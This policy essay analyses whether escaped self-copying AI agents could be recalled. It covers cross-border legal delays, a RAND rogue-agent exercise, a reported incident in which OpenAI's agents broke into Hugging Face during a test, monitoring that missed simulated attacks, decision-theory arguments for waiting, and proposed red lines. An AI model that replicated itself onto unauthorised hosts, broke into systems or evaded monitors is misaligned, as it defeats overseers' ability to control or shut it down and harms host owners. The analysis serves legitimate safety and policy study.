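Police generally may not search or change a computer in another country without that country's permission. The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on computer crime, lets them read data without that permission if the data is public or if someone with the legal right to disclose it agrees to share it. Neither exception lets them delete anything. The FBI's warrants against the PlugX malware, for example, covered only computers in the United States. If an agent routes its traffic through other people's connections, police may not know which country to ask.

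The formal route is a request for mutual legal assistance. Police send the request to an authority in their own government, which passes it to its counterpart abroad. The counterpart then finds a local prosecutor or judge to act on it. In 2013, a review group set up by President Obama reported that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. In the worked example, ten copies would grow to about three-quarters of a million in two months.

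Some legal routes are faster. Countries in the Budapest Convention keep contact points open day and night so that police can ask one another to preserve data before someone deletes it. A 2023 European Union regulation gives service providers ten days to hand over electronic evidence, or eight hours in an emergency. But governments designed these arrangements for collecting evidence, and an order to hand over logs does not stop an AI copy from running.

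A chain of copies makes the delays add up. Palisade's test chain reached four countries in under three hours. If investigators had to ask each country in turn where the next copy had gone, three requests at ten months each would take two and a half years. They could send all the requests at once if they had another way to find the hosts, such as a website that every copy contacts, but a self-sufficient agent might not provide one.

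A few days of paperwork could decide whether a recall succeeds. If removal took three days instead of one, defenders in the worked example would have to cover 97 per cent of the hosts that received new copies, up from 87 per cent. If it took four, covering every host would not be enough. A few uncooperative countries could therefore defeat a recall that everyone else carried out well, particularly if the agent learned to favour hosts there.

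Some cooperation across borders is still possible, as the joint actions against Emotet and Kimwolf showed. Companies can act on a warning from abroad without waiting for a treaty request, so in an emergency most early removals would probably be voluntary. Voluntary removal works best when the warning is credible and the company loses little by acting on it.

### What officials did in RAND's exercise

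In 2025 RAND tested how American officials might respond to rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the two-hour exercise, called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. They included current and former officials, and some players in two of the groups had direct experience of their roles.

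The players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. All four groups tried to identify the attacker because the best response depended on who it was, and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks.

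While players were unsure who was responsible, they looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was. They favoured strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also doubted whether the government could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale, and they did not know which ones to disconnect first or what the economic effects would be.

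In the second part of the exercise, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories. Every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and wished a private channel to Beijing already existed. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively because the agents had spread so far.

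That pessimism is weak evidence about whether recall is possible, since the designers decided in advance how far the agents would spread. The exercise is better evidence about what officials would do in the first week. It probably makes the decision to act look easier than it would be, because the players were responding to an attack that killed 26 people. They never had to decide whether to disrupt the economy over copies that had done nothing noticeable.

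Attribution was also slow in the real incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and described an autonomous agent system, but OpenAI did not publicly say its models were responsible until 21 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI ran those models itself and had records of the test they came from. If an open-weight model that thousands of people use were responsible, there might be no company that could identify the system as its own.

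The channel that the RAND players wanted is now planned. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those communications could help if one side's emergency measures looked like an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported in November that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the AI channel as a plan. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis comes. If the channel had never been used, the government receiving the first message would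 still have to decide whether to believe it.

### Reasons to wait

Removal is easiest when there are few copies, but that is also when the case for it looks weakest. Ten copies doing freelance work on rented GPUs harm no identifiable person. An official who disrupts a cloud company to remove them will have to justify the disruption, and if the removal works, there will be no damage to point to. An official who waits can say, often correctly, that the evidence was unclear.

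The costs of a shutdown also fall on firms that can easily add them up, while the benefits are spread over everyone. A cloud company that suspends a customer by mistake loses income and may lose the customer. A developer that withdraws a model cuts off everyone who pays for it.

The AI Kill Switch Act has penalties meant to overcome this reluctance. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts them at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer that earned more than $20 million a day ($7.3 billion a year) from one system would lose more revenue by obeying the order than it would pay in fines for ignoring it, although defying the government would have other costs.

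The Kill Switch Act would also give developers 15 days to report an incident, long enough for copies that double every 3 days to increase 32-fold. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would allow seven days, according to a commentary on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Copies doubling at the same rate would still increase fivefold in that time. The Kill Switch Act would exclude incidents during structured testing and cover only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

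Confidence in a future off switch can also encourage delay. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has said we will "always have something to stop them". Leaders who believe this have less reason to pay for preparations now.

People other than criminals might also want the copies to survive. A government might tolerate copies that mostly harm its rivals, or quietly keep some for spying, especially if it suspected that other countries were doing the same. Hobbyists might restart an escaped agent because it was famous.

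Organisations can reduce the temptation to wait by deciding in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI changed its procedures after the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, a monitoring system now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

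Such a rule works only when monitoring detects the suspicious activity. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times, and half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials. A company can also apply the rule only to agents on its own servers. No organisation has the authority to pause suspicious activity on everyone else's machines for 30 minutes, let alone until somebody has investigated.

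### Can willingness keep up with the copies?

Governments may become much more willing to act once the harm is obvious, so their reluctance to act against a few harmless copies is a poor guide to how they would respond to dangerous ones. The response to the Hugging Face incident gives some support for this. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and OpenAI had overhauled its emergency procedures by early September. But the bill was still in committee at the end of November. A government that needs a new law may take months or years to act, even if companies can change their own rules within weeks.

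The reply is that the number of copies may rise faster than governments' willingness to remove them. Suppose the copies in the worked example first cause visible harm when there are 1,000 of them. If governments take two weeks to agree on a response, they will face about 25,000 copies, and if they take four weeks, about 360,000. By then, to remove the copies, they may have to accept much greater losses than those they were debating at the start.

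This depends heavily on the speed of growth. If the copies doubled every 30 days, their number would grow by less than 40 per cent during two weeks of argument, and willingness to remove them could easily keep up. It also depends on harm rising gradually. If copies spread quietly and then all did serious damage at once, the first clear warning would come when removal was already most expensive.

The forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players acted too late. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that they agreed to shut AI down internationally, but doing so took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. They based this judgment on what they believed a superintelligent AI could do, so it is weak evidence about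 less capable copies. The delay of a few months is more believable, and rather short for a worldwide agreement.

The point of no return depends on what people will accept, so copies can pass it and later become recallable again. Suppose copies of a small model run on a million cheap TV boxes and commit advertising fraud. Replacing the boxes at $55 each would cost $55 million, and someone would also have to find them and persuade their owners. Nobody would pay that to stop advertising fraud, so the copies would stay. If the same copies began to disable hospitals, governments could find the money in a day.

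Governments would find it much harder to create the necessary arrangements in a day. Somebody would need the authority to disconnect the boxes, a list of their owners, and contacts in every country where they had been sold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), another RAND report, recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and that developers and governments improve coordination across borders. With those arrangements in place, governments might recall a population of copies that would otherwise grow too large for them to recall while they were still negotiating, even if the copies, machines and removal tools were the same in both cases.

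## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Delay makes recall harder once copies are spreading, but before anyone releases the first copy, it can be useful because it keeps the choice open while people learn more. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. Using it, we can turn the claim that an escape must be prevented because it may be irreversible into a calculation of how likely recall would have to be before holding back stopped being worthwhile.

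The theory is about decisions, so it applies when developers decide whether to publish the weights of a model that can copy itself, or whether to give an agent enough freedom to get out. This holds even though usually nobody decides that an AI should escape.

### Forests and a ring road

The idea that waiting has value before an irreversible step comes from two papers on land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows how valuable it would be intact. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, planners who preserve the land can still build on it later, but they can't restore it once they have built.

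Planners usually judge such a project by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results, and going ahead if the total is positive. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages in this way take irreversible steps too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average result. They go wrong because they ignore what they might learn later. If they keep the forest and find that it has little value, they can still build the road, but once they have built the road, finding out that the forest was precious is no use to them.

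The usual calculation leaves out quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting to someone who expects to learn more before choosing again, minus its value to someone who does not. It is never negative, because a person can always ignore new information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare it to a tax on development. Planners who ignored future information would still make the right choice if they had to pay this amount to build now.

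### A two-period example

Suppose a developer must decide whether to release a system that can copy itself. The numbers in this example are invented and cover the effects on everyone. Releasing the system brings an immediate benefit of 10. Later, there is a 90 per cent chance that the copies prove benign and bring a further benefit of 20, and a 10 per cent chance that they prove harmful and do harm of 200. Nobody can recall them. If the developer waits, it gives up the first 10 but learns whether the system is benign. If it is, the developer can then release it for the later benefit of 20.

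- **Release now:** 10 + 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = 8.
- **Never release:** 0.
- **Wait, learn, then decide:** 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18.

If the choice were between now and never, the developer should release the system. But waiting is better than either.

The quasi-option value also depends on what waiting is worth if the developer learns nothing. In that case, a late release would be worth 18 − 20 = −2, so the developer would not release the system, and waiting would be worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 18 − 0 = 18.

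This differs from the gain from waiting instead of releasing now, which is 18 − 8 = 10. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which here is also 10. Some sources use "quasi-option value" for the smaller number, 10. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the value of the better immediate commitment, which here is the 8 from releasing now. Traeger shows that either measure leads to the right decision if used consistently.

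Waiting gives up 10 in early benefits but avoids a 10 per cent chance of losing 200, an average loss of 20. The later benefit of a benign system is the same either way. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the equivalent rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

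The option to wait changes the decision only if the probability of harm is between 5 and about 14 per cent. In that range, a developer that overlooked this option would release the system when it should wait. Below 5 per cent, the developer should release the system now. Above about 14 per cent, even a developer that could not wait should not release it.

### If recall might work

The example assumes that nobody can recall the copies. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose that defenders can recall harmful copies with probability r, and that a successful recall limits the total loss to 20 instead of 200. Releasing now is then worth 8 + 18r. Waiting is still worth 18, because a developer that learns the system is harmful never releases it. Releasing now is therefore better once r exceeds about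 56 per cent.

Waiting might also fail to provide an answer. If the probability that it provides one is q, and recall is impossible, waiting is worth 18q. This is less than the 8 from releasing now when q is below about 44 per cent.

The two assumptions interact. The better the chance of recall, the more confident the developer has to be that waiting will teach it something.

| Chance of recall | Value of releasing now | Value of waiting if an answer is certain | Quasi-option value | Chance of an answer above which waiting is better |
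|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 18 | 18 | 44% |
| 10% | 9.8 | 18 | 18 | 54% |
| 25% | 12.5 | 18 | 15.5 | 65% |
| 50% | 17 | 18 | 11 | 91% |
| 75% | 21.5 | 18 | 6.5 | Waiting is never better |

The quasi-option value falls in the lower rows because a late release is worthwhile even without an answer when the chance of recall exceeds 11 per cent.

The 56 per cent threshold depends on these numbers. If harmful copies caused a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, releasing now would be better than waiting only if the chance of recall exceeded 96 per cent. A model that needs a data centre might conceivably meet that threshold, but a small model on household devices almost certainly would not, because few of the recall tools can reach it.

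Delay can also be useful when nobody learns anything. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delaying is better only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action to become more beneficial. Defenders could use the time to prepare for a recall, for example by setting up identity checks at cloud companies. If this raised the chance of recall from zero to more than 56 per cent, releasing the system later would be better than releasing it immediately, even if the developer still did not know whether it was harmful.

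Nobody has estimated quasi-option value for a self-copying AI, and the environmental estimates in the OECD's review vary widely. A study of tropical forests in Costa Rica found that quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, a closely related measure, the cost of committing immediately, was more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay for the cleanup.

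### Does expecting to learn always favour caution?

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that it does not. He compared people who start with the same uncertainty but expect to learn different amounts before their next decision. For a yes-or-no choice about a completely irreversible step, he found what Arrow, Fisher and Henry would expect. If holding back is right for people who expect to learn little, it is also right for those who expect to learn more. Releasing the system in the example is a choice of this kind.

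When people choose how large an irreversible step to take, expecting better information does not always lead them to take a smaller one. In one of Epstein's models, a planner decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, and paves less if better information is coming. In another, a person decides how much money to spend before finding out what the rest will earn. Spending is the irreversible step here. Expecting to learn more is a reason to save, because the person will be able to use the savings better. But it also makes the person expect to be better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. In this model, people who expect to learn more spend more if a standard measure of their risk aversion is above one, and less if it is below one.

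He found a similar ambiguity for a company that has to buy equipment before it knows the price of its product. A developer planning a data centre is in much the same position. If it expects to learn which models are safe to run, it might build a larger one because it will be able to use the capacity better.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues in reply that expecting to learn more favours caution in more cases than economists generally recognise. It says the effect can still fail when people are reluctant to shift benefits from one period to another, which is consistent with Epstein's savings model.

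Epstein's objection is therefore stronger against caution about investment than against caution about releasing self-copying systems. A company can invest less by building a smaller data centre, but it can't rely on keeping a release small by starting with fewer copies. If the copies multiply faster than defenders remove them, a release of ten can end up as large as a release of a thousand. The choice is then close to the yes-or-no case, in which Epstein's proof supports waiting.

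### What if only use can teach us?

Another objection is that waiting may teach nobody anything, because people learn what a technology does by using it. In the example, q would then be zero, so waiting would be worth nothing and the developer should release the system for its expected value of 8.

In a reply to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger if developing a resource is the only way to learn about it. They call this kind of learning dependent. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. But they argue that independent learning, which doesn't require development, is often more relevant. Biologists can study whether the plants in a forest have medical uses without anyone clearing the forest.

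They add that even when learning requires some use, a small amount may be enough. A company can drill an exploratory well to find out whether a field contains oil, without developing the whole field. This is less reassuring for self-copying AI because, unlike a well, the AI can multiply. A small trial on the open internet could become the irreversible step it was supposed to inform.

Developers can learn a good deal without such a trial. The Toronto and Palisade experiments showed how well agents can copy themselves, without giving them unrestricted internet access. A company can also learn from ordinary use of a model on its own servers, where it can still switch the model off. Neither source shows directly how criminals would use released copies, or whether governments would make the sacrifices needed to remove them. The behaviour of weaker systems may also be a poor guide to that of stronger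 ones.

A contained test doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a test clears every benign system but catches only a fraction t of the harmful ones. Testing first and releasing whatever passes is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × (1 − t) × 200, or 20t − 2. This is more than the 8 from releasing now if the test catches over half of the harmful systems. If it catches 80 per cent, the plan is worth 14. But if the developers wrongly believe that the test catches every harmful system when it catches only 30 per cent, the plan is worth 4, and they would have done better on average to release the system at once.

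### Irreversible losses from waiting

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports a version of this reasoning. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people gather information. In the example, the premium is the early benefit of 10.

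But Sunstein also argues that precautions can themselves cause irreversible losses. His main example is global warming. Emissions can do permanent damage, but a country that spends heavily on cutting them cannot get the money back if the danger turns out to be small. The OECD makes the same point and concludes that an analysis has to include both kinds of irreversibility.

The losses from waiting to release an AI system could include people who die of a disease it would have helped to cure. These deaths are as permanent as any harm escaped copies might do, and the calculation should include them. If the early benefits in the example were worth more than 20 instead of 10, the developer should release the system now.

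Waiting and releasing both cause permanent losses, but these losses do not cancel out. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. He distinguishes two more useful meanings: the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique. Quasi-option value concerns only flexibility. A developer that waits never gets the first 10 back, but it can still choose whether to release the system, a choice it would lose by releasing it.

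Waiting can reduce flexibility too, if an opportunity passes. With AI, the most obvious way this could happen is that a rival releases a similar system first. Suppose this happens with probability s, just before the cautious developer gets its answer. The world then has the copies anyway, with an average later value of −2, and the developer has gained nothing by giving up the early 10. Waiting is worth 18(1 − s) − 2s, or 18 − 20s, so it is worse than releasing now if s exceeds 50 per cent.

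The argument that waiting achieves little if a rival will release anyway is convenient for many developers, since each can point to the others. It also treats the rival's decision as fixed. If rivals are more willing to wait when they see others waiting, a developer that releases its system makes its rivals more likely to release theirs, which is the risk it used as an excuse. An agreement among developers could restore much of the value of waiting, but only if it covered most of those capable of releasing such a system.

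### The precautionary principle and maximin

People often defend caution about AI with the precautionary principle, which has several versions. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes a strong version, in which anyone who creates a potential risk has to prove that it is acceptable, and governments should regulate even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The argument for waiting is different because it depends on how likely and how large the harm is, and on whether anyone will learn anything by waiting.

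Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle as "literally paralyzing", because every option, including inaction, carries some risk. If waiting might lead to deaths, the principle forbids waiting as well as release. To apply it, people have to decide which risks count, for example by treating the status quo as safe. That may be reasonable for a self-copying system that nobody urgently needs, but they have to argue for it separately.

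A third approach is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. In the example, the worst result of releasing now is 10 − 200 = −190, while the worst result of waiting for a conclusive answer is 0. Maximin therefore rules out releasing now, no matter how unlikely the harm is. It does so even if recall is certain, because the worst result of releasing now would then be 10 − 20 = −10, which is still worse than 0.

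| Approach | What someone has to assume | Original example | Harm has a 1% probability | Recall is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, including quasi-option value | Rough probabilities and values, a choice that stays open, and a good chance of learning | Wait (18 against 8) | Release now (27.8 against 19.8) | Release now (26 against 18) |
| Strong precautionary principle | That release needs proof of safety and waiting does not | Wait for proof | Wait for proof | Wait for proof, since recall still has a cost |
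| Maximin | A list of possible outcomes, and a reason to ignore their probabilities | Do not release now | Do not release now | Do not release now |

Maximin ranks waiting no higher than never releasing the system, because the worst outcome of both is 0. It also ranks releasing now above waiting if there is any chance, even one in a million, that a rival will release an equally harmful system. The worst outcome of waiting then becomes −200, while the worst outcome of releasing now is −190, assuming that a second release would add no further harm.

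The best reason to consider maximin is that nobody knows the real probabilities. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein proposes a second principle of special precautions against catastrophic outcomes. He bases it partly on the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. He also thinks that people sometimes underestimate the expected harm of a catastrophic risk, and that politicians put off precautions whose costs are immediate but whose benefits come much later.

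Quasi-option value is still relevant when probabilities are unknown. The OECD notes that waiting may provide better information about them. For self-copying AI, one useful probability to learn would be the chance of recall, r, which researchers could start to estimate with a removal experiment on a closed network. A developer could wait for the results without first settling on a figure for r.

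## Whether irreversibility justifies a bright line, and where to draw it

A developer that works out the value of waiting is still making a trade-off, and may choose release if the chance of recall is high enough. A bright line rules out such trade-offs by forbidding an act or event outright, however good the case for an exception looks at the time. Irreversibility alone can't justify such a rule, because people take irreversible steps every day, and most of them do no great harm.

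### From "hard to undo" to "never allow"

The earlier example of a developer releasing whatever passes an imperfect test helps show what else the argument needs. As before, 10 per cent of systems are harmful, and the test clears every benign one. A permanent ban is worth 0. How often must the test catch harmful systems before case-by-case judgement is better than the ban?

| Harm done by copies nobody recalls | Benefit of a benign system | Chance of recall | Share of harmful systems the test must catch |
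|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | None | 10% |
| 2,000 | 20 | None | 91% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 50% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 20 | None | 99.1% |
| 200 | 0.2 | None | 99.1% |

With the original numbers, even a poor test is better than a ban, even though nobody can recall the copies. A ban becomes attractive if the harm is much larger or the forbidden activity is worth very little. Doubts about recall matter less than either of these, since moving from an even chance of recall to none raises the required accuracy only from 82 to 91 per cent.

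The most promising argument for a bright line is the low benefit of what it would forbid, because people can agree on that without agreeing on the size of the catastrophe. Hardly anyone has a legitimate use for an AI system that installs itself on strangers' computers. But the case for a rule depends heavily on exactly what it forbids, since many people have a use for a model that can install software on a server.

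### Why case-by-case judgement can fail

People who judge individual cases usually improve because they see the results of their mistakes. A bank that approves bad loans loses money and tightens its standards. If the first serious mistake is permanent, the people judging learn from it too late.

Many developers would also be judging separately whether their systems are safe. Suppose ten developers each have a harmful system, and each has an independent 9 per cent chance of missing the problem. The chance that at least one of them releases its system is then 61 per cent. Each developer can correctly believe that its own test is good, even though the group is more likely than not to fail. A ban would stop the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, but only if developers obey it.

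A fixed rule is also easier to check, because an inspector can ask whether a forbidden event took place without reconstructing a company's estimates of harm and benefit. Outsiders can also see when a company abandons a written rule. Anthropic put a threshold for self-replication in writing in 2023, so outsiders can date its changes to the day. If it had only promised to use good judgement, its standards could have fallen just as far without anyone noticing.

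Rules can fail because their authors have to anticipate the cases they will apply to. A ban on copying model weights would miss personality self-replicators, which copy only text files, but a ban broad enough to include every program that starts another program would cover much of ordinary computing.

### Known and unknown thresholds

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, found in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that whether countries cooperate to avert a feared catastrophe depends on whether they know where the danger begins. If they know, a treaty only has to coordinate them, since no country wants to be the one that triggers the catastrophe. Otherwise, each is tempted to do a little less than its share.

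Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this idea in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), a laboratory experiment with groups of ten players. Players could pay into a common fund, and they all lost money if the group contributed too little. In one version, they knew that the group needed 150 units. In another, they knew only that the required total was between 100 and 200. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, even when they were unsure how bad the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

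Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a unit costs the contributor 1, and a catastrophe costs each player 30. If the group needs exactly 150 units and the other nine players have given 135, the last player will pay 15 to avoid losing 30. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra unit in that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the player who pays 1 for it. Each player therefore stops paying, although they would all be better off if everyone continued.

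With these prices, self-interest is enough to sustain cooperation if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 30 units. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in a second experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the uncertainty was small and almost never did when it was large.

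The point at which escaped AI copies become impossible to recall is very uncertain. It depends on how fast the copies spread, which hosts they can use and how much disruption governments will accept, and nobody has measured any of these. On Barrett's reasoning, an agreement to stay just short of that point would probably fail.

It would help if governments agreed on a clear line somewhere earlier, but less than the experiments might suggest. The players cooperated because they faced a real loss just beyond a known point. A line that diplomats choose has no such loss just beyond it, so a developer that crosses it slightly may suffer nothing. The parties would have to impose penalties themselves, for example by shutting violators out of their markets. A clear line makes this easier because everyone can tell who crossed it. Removal experiments could also help by narrowing the range in which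 the real threshold might lie.

Self-copying AI also differs from the climate game because climate efforts add up, so nine countries can partly make up for a tenth that does nothing. A single developer or criminal can cause an AI to escape, however careful the others are. An agreement therefore has to include nearly everyone who could cause an escape, and it needs a plan for one caused by someone who never signed.

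### Five places for the line

A rule could forbid any of five things, from a model being able to copy itself to its copies being beyond recall. To compare how much time each would leave defenders, suppose that copies double every 3 days, as in the worked example, and that recall becomes practically impossible at 100,000 copies. One copy would multiply to that number in about 50 days.

| What the rule forbids | How easily people can observe it | Time left to act | Harmless activity it catches |
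|---|---|---|---|
| A model able to copy itself | Fairly easily, by testing before release, though results can be ambiguous | Probably months or years | A great deal, including most capable coding agents |
| Any attempt at unauthorised copying | Easily on monitored servers, hardly at all elsewhere | Perhaps under an hour before a copy exists | Some, such as clumsy attempts to deploy or back up software |
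| The first running copy outside authorised hosts | Clear once someone finds it, but easy to miss | About 50 days, less the time needed to find it | Very little, if the rule defines "authorised" well |
| A self-sustaining population | Only by tracking copies over several generations | About 40 days, less the time needed to measure growth | Almost none |
| The loss of practical recall | Mostly in hindsight | None | None |

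Drawing the line at **the ability to copy** is attractive because developers can test for it while they still control the model. Full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026, nearly two years after the Fudan result, so this line gives an early warning. But copying requires ordinary skills, such as finding a server, moving a large file and fixing a failed installation, and removing them all would make a coding agent much less useful. A model that fails to copy itself in a test may also succeed with a better harness.

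**An attempt** is better evidence that something has gone wrong. A developer that sees an agent try to copy its weights to an outside server without permission should stop the agent and investigate, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Attempts are therefore a good warning sign inside a company, but a poor basis for an international rule, because nobody can watch for them on the private machines where people run open-weight models. An agent's intent can also be unclear, since it might send a model to an outside server only because it picked the wrong address for a backup.

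**The first copy outside authorised hosts** is easier to define, provided the rule specifies whose authority counts. A host could count as authorised if its owner has agreed to run the copy and an identifiable person is responsible for the copy and can stop it. The rule would then allow backups, cloud services that automatically start extra copies when demand rises, and hobbyists running Qwen at home. A copy on a hacked server would break the rule. So would one on a GPU that an agent had rented with a stolen identity, because the person named on the account would not know about it. To include personality self-replicators, the rule would have to define a copy as a working agent, wherever its model runs.

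The difficulty is finding the copy. If defenders took a week to find it, as OpenAI did to discover the Hugging Face break-in, they would have only about five copies to remove. If they took 20 days, there would be about 100, with 30 days left.

**A self-sustaining population** is closer to the outcome that motivates the irreversibility argument, because a copy that dies out by itself does no lasting harm. But defenders would have to estimate whether copies were multiplying faster than they were disappearing, and they might have found only a few of the copies. In the example, the population reaches ten copies on about the tenth day, and from then on it is almost certain to last. A government that waited for a reliable estimate would lose much of its remaining time, and the only benefit would be avoiding the work of removing a few copies that might have disappeared anyway.

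**The loss of practical recall** is the outcome a bright line is meant to prevent, but it is a poor place to draw the line. Nobody can tell in advance how many copies would make recall impractical, and the number depends on what governments are prepared to do. By the time defenders know the line has been crossed, it is too late for the rule to prevent the loss.

The first copy outside authorised hosts therefore seems the best place for a prohibition, because making such a copy has almost no legitimate value and a line there leaves time to respond. A model's ability to copy itself is more useful as a trigger for precautions, such as protecting the weights better and testing how to remove copies, than as a reason to ban the model.

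### What the published red lines forbid

The best-known wording of such a line comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, published after their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, states as its first red line that AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

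Because the wording is "be able to", a system would cross the line by having the ability, even if it never used it. The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the line, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also wanted countries to make market access depend on meeting common standards, which would add some of the consequences that an agreement alone lacks.

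The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Call does not mention self-replication, so it does not support any of the five places for drawing the line.

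Replication appears only in the questions and answers that the organisers publish with the Call, for instance on the page of the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. They give the example of a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They list this under AI behaviours, but the word "capable" again draws the line at what a system can do rather than what it does. They add that the campaign does not endorse any particular line, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

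The termination principle, another of their examples, more closely addresses the loss of recall. It would ban developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. Taken literally, this could rule out every capable open-weight model, since its maker cannot switch off other people's copies. Z.AI, which publishes such models, signed the Call. This is consistent because signing does not commit anyone to the examples, but it suggests that agreement will be harder to reach once the lines are specific.

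The World Economic Forum (2025) describes red lines as boundaries that AI systems must not cross, and gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example. This line prohibits the act but not the ability, so it would allow a model that could copy itself but never did.

Neither the Beijing statement nor the Call's example specifies which human must give permission. A criminal who orders an agent to spread has explicitly authorised it to copy itself. The Beijing wording might still prohibit this, because it also requires human assistance, but the Call's example arguably would not. Requiring the consent of each host's owner would close this gap.

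Some readers think the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is too broad. In the comments on a forum post announcing the Call, one pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, a long-established search method, also contain entities that replicate. Another answered that such programs stay contained and are easy to switch off, unlike software that keeps copying itself to other machines. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on where the copies go, which the example does not mention.

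### How the companies moved their thresholds

The leading companies were loosening their lines on self-replication while campaigners were asking for firmer ones. Air and colleagues reported these changes, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents confirm them and give some of the reasons.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that replication stopped triggering stricter safeguards automatically in October 2024, before the February 2026 rewrite. From then on, a model that reached the new checkpoint would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since decided that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not require the next level of protection.

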